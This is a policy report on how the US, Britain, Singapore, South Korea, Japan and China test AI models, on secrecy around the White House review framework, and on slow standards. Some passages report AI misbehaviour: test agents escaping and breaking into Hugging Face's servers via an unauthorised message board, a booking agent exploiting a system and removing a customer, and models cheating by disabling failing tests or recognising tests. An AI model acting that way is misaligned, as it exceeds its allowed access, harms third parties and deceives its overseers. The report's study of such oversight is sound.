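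The center still published some work. In July it and UK AISI released the assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, and on 24 November it released the draft guideline on measuring uplift. The instruction may therefore have been temporary, or it may have allowed exceptions. Both publications would have been relatively easy to approve, because the July assessment concerned a Chinese model already on the market, and the November draft explains how to run a study and reports no results for any model.

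The center does not appear to have published an evaluation of an American model on its own since the reported instruction, but it had rarely done so before. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those reports show that a government can publicly describe its tests of leading American models. However, the models of 2026 are far more capable, and a detailed report on one could do more harm.

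### Another director leaves

Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed this on the record on 20 July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting head. An unnamed department official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). In the statement Mitchell quoted, the spokesman who announced the appointment in April did not call it temporary. The department expected to name a new director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

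Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why the government had replaced two directors, removed the page on testing agreements and blocked the center's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna said both directors had reportedly been forced out, but the public evidence for this is much weaker for Fall than for Burns.

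Khanna also asked about Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. The president's AI Action Plan had told the center to study how far the models repeat them and, where appropriate, to publish the results. News reports said that the center had left this subject out of its latest evaluations. If so, the administration had stopped publicising findings that it had asked for and that would mostly have embarrassed a foreign rival. That would make it harder to explain the cuts as simply a way of protecting American companies.

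### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official said the voluntary framework was finished. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments for the most advanced American models. The White House did not publish the text. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over government accountability, quotes an official as telling Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

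AI Now Institute's *the new secret white house ai rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants with access to the details of the White House AI framework. Developers of open-source models have mostly been left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A large developer can therefore prepare its next model for the government's review, while a smaller one may not know what the review involves. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the text (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

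Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list, which Protect Democracy posted. The list includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

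The government cited three of the Act's exemptions to withhold that document. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects certain discussions within and between agencies. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark that the framework was unclassified, unless part of it is classified or its status changed. Exemption 5 may not apply if companies outside the government have read the document. A judge can inspect withheld records in private to decide whether the exemptions apply.

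Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing could affect work like the joint tests with UK AISI, which has its own agreements with American developers.

### An informal reporting line

By November, the center's staff reportedly answered to the White House as well as to NIST. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cites two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters had reported in October that some of the center's officials would move to the White House. The White House did not answer the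 AP's specific questions about the center.

An informal reporting line is hard to check because it need not appear on an organisation chart. It could also weaken a formal safeguard. Congress could ask the commerce secretary for the correspondence if a Commerce official changed a finding, but there might be no record to request if a White House adviser suggested the change by phone. Critics told the AP that the administration could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give a small office more prominence, and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The center had little influence over the June suspension of Anthropic's models, and testers who know the president's advisers personally would be harder to ignore in the next crisis.

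### How much should stay secret?

Secrecy has benefits in testing models for cyber abilities. Publishing the benchmark tasks would spoil the test and could teach attackers. A developer who knew the threshold for review could keep a model just below it. If detailed results were published, a hostile government could learn what kinds of systems a model can break into before anyone has repaired them. Developers may also speak more openly about a weakness if they know that competitors will not read about it.

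The case for secrecy depends on what the government is keeping secret. The benchmark tasks and some of the results need strong protection, but the rules for taking part need much less. Protect Democracy says it wants the framework's text, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, not classified benchmarks or thresholds. NIST's face recognition tests show that a tester can publish its rules and scores while keeping its data secret.

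Without outside checks, mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected. For example, a fault in the test environment could stop a model's agent from connecting to its target. The model would then score poorly, the NSA would not designate it as covered, and the government would never ask for the 30 days of access. When NIST published its DeepSeek results, outsiders could at least see how the center had weighted the subjects and argue for different weights. Nobody outside the government can make a similar argument about the classified benchmark.

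The investigation of a serious incident in July 2026 shows how much testers can disclose about a sensitive subject. AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published a separate analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Other laboratories could use these findings to check their own test environments, but they cannot tell whether the government's framework tests for the same failure, as Protect Democracy points out in its complaint.

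The incident had already happened, so describing it was less risky than describing an attack that a model could still carry out. When an attack is still possible, a government could withhold the finding until the affected companies had repaired the flaw, as security researchers commonly do, and then publish it.

### The NSA as both author and judge

The NSA helps set the threshold for covered models, and its director then decides which models have crossed it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that combining these roles leaves no outside experts to catch errors, which weakens the framework's credibility. The other agencies that helped design the process can question a decision, but they share responsibility for the design.

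Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centers to assess models for the agencies, which would still make the final decision. The centers are private or university-run organizations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Her examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centers already have secure buildings and staff with clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

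The proposal deals better with companies' influence than with the government's. These centers get their money from the agencies whose work they would check, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses that Liu names. Managers of a center that often contradicted its sponsor might worry about their next contract. Even so, a second team that repeated some of the tests could find a broken environment or a wrongly marked answer, because finding such errors requires skill more than political independence. The extra step would take some of the 30 days, though the two teams could work at the same time.

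MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which have some of the relevant expertise, were founding members of the consortium. They could help write public methods there and apply them to secret models under separate contracts, which would connect two kinds of work that the consortium's agreement keeps apart.

Members of Congress have also proposed strengthening the center's legal position. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would write the center's duties into law and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would move the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license independent auditors of AI models. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, War or State Department, partly because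 the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety. A legal mandate would make the center harder to abolish, but an administration could still replace its director or hold back its reports unless Congress also protected the director's job and set rules for publication.

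## How do other governments work with industry on AI testing?

Britain tests AI models in a state laboratory, while Singapore pairs companies with private testers. Public institutes in South Korea and Japan sign voluntary agreements with companies. China requires companies to test chatbots before releasing them to the public.

| | Who runs the tests | Who pays | Who sees unreleased models | What becomes public | How companies take part |
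|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Members, who mainly develop methods | Members | The center, under separate agreements | Joint results, once NIST publishes them | Sign a research agreement |
| Britain | Government staff | Taxpayers | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | Some results, free software | Give access voluntarily |
| Singapore | Private testing firms | Mostly the companies, it seems | Testers may see a product before launch | Case studies, free software | Join a foundation or volunteer a product |
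| South Korea | A public institute | Taxpayers | Nobody, as of August 2026 | A few results | Sign memoranda or join a small consortium |
| China | The company or a firm it hires | The company | The regulator can check a service before launch | A list of registered services | The law requires it |

### Britain's state laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department, and its own researchers write and run its tests. It grew out of a taskforce that ministers set up in 2023 with £100 million, so it does not depend on developers' fees.

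Developers let the institute test some models before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) describes one such test, in which an unreleased OpenAI model tried the same kind of simulated network attack as Kimi K3 and completed it in two of ten attempts.

A state laboratory can change a test in a week if a new model makes the old one too easy, without waiting for consortium members to agree. But no competitor, customer or standards body has approved the new test, so the laboratory has to persuade them to take the result seriously.

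The institute's main result so far is a broad picture of how the leading models are changing. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the institute said its experts had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, but that this was getting harder. The experts needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The report did not name the two models, so companies could not use the finding to choose between products.

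The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes Inspect as a way to spread consistent safety testing. The software sends questions to a model, handles errors and records the answers. When two laboratories both use it, a programming mistake at one is less likely to make their scores differ, although they can still choose different prompts or graders.

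The main weakness of the British design is that access is voluntary. A developer that disliked a published result could withhold its next model from testing, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful.

### Singapore's foundation and its private testers

Singapore's programme is the closest to a membership club. The country's media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), owns the not-for-profit AI Verify Foundation, which runs the programme, according to the foundation's *About the Foundation*. PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) lists seven founding "premier" members: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company set up by the state investor Temasek. More than 60 others, including Meta and Singapore Airlines, joined as general members.

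The AI Verify Foundation's charter gives premier members a formal power that no company has in the NIST consortium. Each has one vote on the governing committee, which guides strategy and the development of the software. General members have no vote. Two-thirds of the premier members must be present, and a simple majority decides, so with the original seven, five members could hold a meeting and three companies could outvote the regulator, IMDA. IMDA probably has the final say anyway, because it owns the foundation and the charter gives premier members no rights under company law.

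The committee's meetings are confidential unless it decides otherwise, so outsiders learn little about who argued for what. But the foundation releases its code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, and members own whatever they build with it. One of its tools, Project Moonshot, tests large language models and applications built on them.

The AI Verify Foundation also arranges tests of real products. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2025 that paired 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The foundation and IMDA, which ran the pilot, then made the scheme permanent. A company brings an application that is live or about to go live, a tester spends up to three months on it, and the two produce a case study or report. The foundation offers limited funding, so the participants presumably bear most of the cost.

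By May 2026 the scheme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). At Changi General Hospital, for example, the firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that junior doctors use to look up treatment guidelines and doses. A general medical benchmark could not show whether the chatbot gives the dose in the hospital's own guidelines. A Thai banking group had its chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

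Singapore has turned this experience into guidance more quickly than NIST has. In October 2026 it published a starter kit for testing AI agents, after consulting more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that testers using the kit check both an agent's result and how the agent reached it. IMDA's chief executive mentioned an incident in which an agent that was asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another customer from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent had booked the class could have passed the agent.

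On the same day, the foundation accredited its first five testing firms. Accreditation is free and lasts a year. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) notes that each firm is recognised only for particular testing skills. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that even an accredited firm's test does not guarantee that a system is safe. The foundation also introduces accredited firms to customers and wants to help their market grow, so it might find it awkward to withdraw a firm's accreditation.

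Singapore is also trying to get its testing methods adopted internationally. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI, to the international subcommittee SC 42. NIST hopes the same subcommittee will take up its own testing draft. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the proposed standard would cover benchmarking and red teaming. NIST plans to leave such methods to an appendix, so the two documents could complement each other.

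The biggest gap in Singapore's scheme is that it does not test the underlying models. A tester may confirm that a hospital chatbot gives correct doses without learning whether the model behind it could help someone make a weapon. Companies also volunteer, partly to publicize their efforts, so those in the case studies are probably better prepared than average.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with its own small consortium. Twenty-four companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum to cooperate on policy, evaluation and research, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. By August 2026 the institute had itself evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, Money Today reports, but none before release, because South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model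 early.

The institute kept its results private for its first year. In December 2025 it published its first evaluation, of a model from the Korean company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) says the model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks. Both models were about a year and a half old by then, so beating them was weak evidence of how Kakao's model compared with its current rivals.

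The choice of a Korean model for the first public result also calls for some caution, because the Korean AI Safety Institute has an interest in favorable results for Korean companies. It says that it will "actively support domestic AI companies" in becoming competitive and entering foreign markets. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that the institute decided in June 2026 to gradually publish more of its results. Publishing a result that embarrassed a Korean developer would be good evidence of the institute's independence.

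That month South Korea also signed two agreements with American developers. The institute and OpenAI will exchange technical information and work on a safety assessment that reflects the Korean language and Korean society, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The science ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic after making arrangements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to 김's *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대* (2026). In August the ministry would not say whether it planned to introduce testing before release, so the memoranda had not yet closed this gap, the main one in the Korean design.

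Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, focuses more on guidance. Its best-known publications are guides to evaluating AI safety and to red teaming, which companies can apply to their own systems. It also started a working group where companies try out evaluation methods in fields such as healthcare and robotics. Like its Korean counterpart, it has an agreement with OpenAI. The weakness of relying on guides is that companies can follow them badly, or not at all, without outsiders finding out.

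The two institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. The Korean side presented its red teaming of models that handle images or sound as well as text.

### China's compulsory tests

Chinese law requires companies to test many AI services before launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion.

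A February 2024 technical document, later developed into a national standard, specifies what the company should measure. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The company can run the tests itself or hire a firm.

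These are definite pass marks, which NIST's planned testing standard will lack. Many companies have complied, and the authorities had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024. But the first category of risk is political content, including anything that violates "socialist core values", and a chatbot that is very good at hacking could still pass the whole test. The public can see which services are registered but not how they scored.

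Reliable information is much scarcer on how Chinese bodies test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. In February 2025, several universities and state-backed laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association has published little about tests of particular models.

### Ten governments in one network

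The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the testing bodies of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Companies attend some of the network's meetings but cannot join.

The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After Britain and the United States renamed their own institutes in 2025, the members discussed renaming the network too, but some objected, the head of the Korean institute told Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. They agreed to the new name that December in San Diego, where Britain also became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations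 driven forward*. The new name suits the group because its members no longer agree on how much to emphasise safety but can still agree on measurement methods, such as how to calculate a margin of error.

In San Diego the members also compared notes with AI companies. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members agreed, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and describing each evaluation separately. It also lists five questions that they left open:

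- Should a test start from a *risk model*, an explanation of how the ability it measures could lead to harm?
- What should a tester with little money do first?
- Which details should testers share?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should testers examine a whole product rather than the model inside it?

The network's members met again in July 2026 in Seoul, alongside a large machine learning conference, with industry leaders and civil society groups. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says they showed one another testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents. The network completed its first best practice document around the same time.

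### The first best practice document

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can score. It builds on NIST's AI 800-2, a draft then only six months old. The network therefore spread the center's ideas to other governments much faster than a standards committee could have, though the guidance is voluntary.

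It usefully distinguishes producing answers from scoring them. Testers should always score every model's answers in the same way. But to find the best each model can do, they may need to prompt the models differently, because a prompt that suits one can confuse another. To learn whether a particular prompt helps, they should use the same prompt for every model.

If a tester tries 50 prompts and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The document therefore suggests splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score.

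This precaution makes scores on a small benchmark less precise. If Scale used only a quarter of DualChem's 600 chemistry questions for the final score, 150 would remain, and the margin of error for a model with 67% accuracy would double from about 3.8 points to 7.5. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb, though, and says a tester with a very large set can adjust prompts on a smaller share of it.

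Other recommendations concern errors that an average score hides. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by looking up a benchmark's answers online or disabling a test that their code failed. A hosting company may also run a compressed version of a model that performs worse than the original. The document advises testers to keep complete records, read some of them, and investigate when their scores differ a lot from the developer's. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample.

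The paper leaves open whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing counts as good practice. Another unsolved problem is that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Some models say in their written reasoning that they have recognised one, but others may notice without saying so, and researchers are still looking for a way to measure this.

Individual members of the network have proposed answers to three of the questions from San Diego. France's institute advises testers with limited resources to first identify which decision the results will inform, then run light tests, and test further only if those find something. Singapore's institute recommends realistic environments for testing whole products. Canada's institute addresses what to share. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

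### One model, many markets

A developer usually sells the same model in all ten members' markets, so differences between the members' tests cost it money. If one country counts any refusal of a dangerous request as a success, while another also requires the model to suggest a safe alternative, a model could pass in the first country and fail in the second with the same behavior. If ten institutes each wanted two weeks with a model before release, one after another, the tests would take 20 weeks, longer than some developers now take to produce a successor.

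Agreement on methods would reduce the duplication, but governments would also have to accept one another's results. In other fields, accreditation bodies from more than 100 economies recognise one another's accredited laboratories, so an exporter can often use one test report in several countries. AI risk has no agreed test for such an arrangement to cover.

Singapore and the United States have published a table that matches Singapore's testing framework with NIST's generative AI profile. The AI Verify Foundation says this will make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries. Companies can see which parts of their paperwork they can use for both frameworks, but neither government has promised to accept the other's tests.

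Some differences between countries' tests are worth keeping. The network's joint exercises showed that safeguards can vary between languages, so South Korea has good reason to want tests in Korean. A second method can also expose a mistake in the first, and it would be easier to train a model to pass one worldwide test than several. Countries might sensibly share a core set of tests and each add their own for language and local law.

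### Where national security stops the sharing

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute proposes sharing different information about a test with three groups. The public should get the test's purpose, method, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. Trusted bodies, such as other governments, can receive more sensitive material under controls. The developer may need everything, including the exact weaknesses. For example, testers might tell the public that they got around a model's safeguards, but give the working method only to the developer and to network members.

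Deciding whom to trust is difficult. A technique that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others, and both safety testers and intelligence services could use it until developers fix the problem. A government might share such a technique with one close ally but not with nine other members. It might also want to keep a software flaw found by a model secret if its own spies could exploit that flaw.

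American policy has made this harder for the other members. In February 2026 NIST said the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as any member might. The White House's unpublished framework may also limit what developers can share with the other members.

The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 had already shown that access can end suddenly. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for South Korea to develop its own foundation model in response. A foreign institute that relies on an American developer to grant access voluntarily also depends on the US government's permission, which a memorandum with the developer cannot guarantee.

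The divide with China is wider still. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes Chinese ambitions to build alternative institutions for governing AI. It also found general agreement at the summer's meetings that independent evaluators are needed in addition to the government institutes.

South Korea sees an opportunity to inspect American and Chinese AI systems if the two countries cannot inspect each other's. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, discusses the idea with the Korean institute's director. South Korea would need the trust of both countries, but it is a military ally of the United States. It would also need developers to hand over models before release, and as of August 2026 no developer, Korean or foreign, had done so for the Korean institute.

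## Do public testing standards arrive too late?

Public testing standards arrive too late if they consist of a fixed set of questions for the leading models, which can now master such a set faster than a committee can agree on one. A standard for how to run and report tests can stay useful for much longer, so it may be worth having even if it takes three years.

### A simple model of the lag

Suppose that a need for a test appears, perhaps because new models can suddenly do something dangerous. The test takes *D* months to develop and agree, and it stays informative until *S* months after the need appeared. Testers can then use it for

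*S* − *D* months

or never, if *D* is at least as large as *S*. A test with a *D* of 12 and an *S* of 30 gives 18 useful months. If the developers of the test worked faster and saved six months, they would add a third to its useful life. If *S* were only 14, the same six months would raise the useful life from two months to eight. Speed therefore matters most when a test is likely to go out of date soon after it is ready.

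*D* includes the time before anyone starts work and the time testers need to adopt the finished method. *S* depends on what the test is for. A test can no longer rank the leading models once they all answer nearly every question correctly, but it could still show whether a cheaper or downloadable model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which people can solve but AI models at first mostly could not, show how *S* can shrink. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that leading models scored under 1% when it launched the third version that March. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

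ISO says that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and its shortest normal schedule is 18 months. The last two columns show how long each version would have been useful for comparing the best models if a committee had started work on the first date in its row:

| Version | Low score | High score | *S* | Useful if *D* = 18 | Useful if *D* = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
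| ARC-AGI-1 | Released November 2019 | 88% in December 2024 | 61 months | 43 months | 25 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% in May 2025 | 96% in November 2026 | 18 months | Never | Never |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% in March 2026 | 100% in November 2026 (adapted setup) | 8 months | Never | Never |

A three-year project on ARC-AGI-3 would end in March 2029, 28 months after a model had solved the whole test. Models still have some room to improve in the standard setup, so *S* is longer than eight months there, but it would have to exceed 36 months for the committee's work to be useful. Three versions of one puzzle test are not enough to establish a trend, and none of them measures danger. Still, Ellison and colleagues found a similar problem in biology tests, where many tasks no longer give useful information.

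The center avoided most of this delay by using an existing test, ARC-AGI-2, in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek. The best model in the comparison scored 79%, and the test could still distinguish between the models.

### A 90-day comment period

NIST published its draft guideline on measuring uplift on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments for 90 days. Six days earlier, Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). At that pace, Google would release another five to seven models before the comment period ended.

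This comparison makes NIST look slower than it is. A new model does not change how researchers should choose a control group or report how many people dropped out, so the guideline could outlast all of those models. An uplift study that follows the guideline is more likely to become outdated, because it measures particular models and may take months to recruit people, train them and mark their work.

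NIST could also shorten the comment period, but this would not save much time. In August 2022 it allowed six weeks for comments on a draft of its AI Risk Management Framework. The same limit would have saved about seven weeks on the uplift guideline, but left a small charity or university less time to respond.

### Five years of public work in the United States

NIST's risk framework took about 18 months from the first request for ideas to the finished document. NIST published a full draft in March 2022 and a second in August. In *NIST releases latest draft of risk management framework for artificial intelligence*, Mitchell (2022) described the second draft as covering security and privacy, among other issues. NIST held its third workshop on the framework that October and released version 1.0 in January 2023.

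| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | NIST asks the public for ideas on a risk framework |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | NIST publishes version 1.0 of the framework |
| November 2023 | NIST announces the consortium |
| January 2024 | The consortium's work begins |
| July 2024 | NIST adds a profile on generative AI to the framework |
| Early 2025 | The consortium apparently goes quiet |
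| May 2026 | NIST renames the consortium and reopens it to new members |
| August 2026 | NIST expects the consortium's work to resume |
| December 2026 | NIST publishes a draft of version 2.0 of the framework |

NIST released version 1.0 of its general AI risk framework eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared, just as a new kind of product was becoming popular. It published the generative AI profile 20 months after ChatGPT's release. Until then, organisations could use the general framework, but they had to work out for themselves how it applied to chatbots.

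The draft of version 2.0 came almost four years after version 1.0. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028, so the draft was not late by NIST's own schedule. Version 1.0 took ten months from its first full draft to the final text. If version 2.0 takes as long, NIST will finish it around October 2027.

NIST's smaller documents also take time. On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people took part in its workshop on handling AI incidents, such as attacks on AI systems and harm from their malfunctions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the workshop's report on 2 November, almost six months later. In the meantime, OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face break-in, about six weeks after it happened. NIST's report summarises what participants said and leaves an update of its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents for later, so new advice will take longer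 than six months.

### Europe changed the law's dates

Late standards have had a larger effect in Europe, because the EU wrote the AI Act assuming that companies could use harmonised standards to show compliance. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a new one of August 2025.

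The first deadline was never realistic. CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) gives an average of 6.1 years from the Commission's request to the standard's listing in the Official Journal, in reply to a complaint that the average is eight. Drafting alone averaged 3.1 years for standards written in Europe. The Commission had allowed less than two years to draft standards in a field with few established methods.

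In October 2025, the two bodies adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, they would skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Two weeks earlier, they had postponed proposals for other AI standards, even though they accepted that some met a market need. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, describes both the emergency measures and the postponement. Delaying the new proposals could help some of the standards already in progress arrive sooner.

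The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the first standard, EN 18286, had been listed in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a Spanish engineering news report from Ingenieros.es. The listing came 41 months after the Commission's request, much faster than the European average but too late for the law's original timetable. The standard covers quality management, or how a company organises and checks its work. The other standards were still unfinished when the European Parliament updated its timeline that month.

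By then the EU had postponed the obligations that the standards were meant to support:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a heavier burden on companies partly to "the delayed preparation of standards". It also cites late preparations by national authorities, so prompt standards alone might not have prevented the delay.

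According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, the Commission originally proposed that the obligations start after a transition period once standards or equivalent specifications were available. For stand-alone systems, they would have started by 2 December 2027 at the latest. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final law has fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are better in one respect, because a company on a standards committee cannot postpone its own obligations by slowing the committee down. But companies may have to comply in December 2027 without a full set of standards.

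The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the law's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. She thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, a problem that finished standards would not solve. The delay also hurts people the Act is supposed to protect. For example, someone whom an AI system wrongly rates as a bad credit risk will wait another 16 months for the Act's safeguards.

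Europe is further behind on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Providers of these models have had obligations since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested a harmonised standard for the models. The Commission refers providers to a code of practice, which helps them comply but does not give them a presumption of conformity. A legislature can therefore require testing before a standard exists, though companies are then less certain how much testing is enough.

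### Why does it take so long?

Consensus takes time even when everyone cooperates. Under ISO's rules, countries normally have 12 weeks to vote on a new project, at least eight to comment on a committee draft, 12 to vote on the draft standard and eight to vote on the final text. These periods add up to 40 weeks, about a quarter of a three-year project. Committees spend much of the rest writing drafts and settling comments, so reducing disagreements would save more time than shortening the ballots.

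Some of Europe's delay comes after the committee has finished. In 2024 the standards bodies took 0.3 years to offer a published standard to the Commission, which then took 0.9 years to list it. The bodies now offer standards as soon as they publish them, and the Commission's listing time fell to 0.7 years in 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC. Together these changes could save about half a year out of 6.1 years, which helps but is not nearly enough to keep up with AI models.

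Money and staff limit how quickly NIST can write and try out methods. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The center has also lost staff, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money.

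NIST has considerably more money for AI than the center does, but it cannot spend all of it on testing advanced models. According to reports on Congress's 2026 spending law, NIST has about $55 million for AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the center. In December 2025, NIST also announced $20 million for two AI centers, run with the non-profit MITRE, that focus on manufacturing and on defending critical infrastructure.

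More money would not solve every staffing problem. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, one reason for Europe's delay is that many of the experts who joined the committee had never drafted a standard. They needed time to learn, however well their employers paid them.

Political interruption probably delayed the consortium by about 18 months, more than half of the time since its work began. But politics cannot explain most of the delay in AI standards generally. Europe's committee worked through that period, with many industry experts and a legal deadline, and still took 41 months to produce its first harmonised standard.

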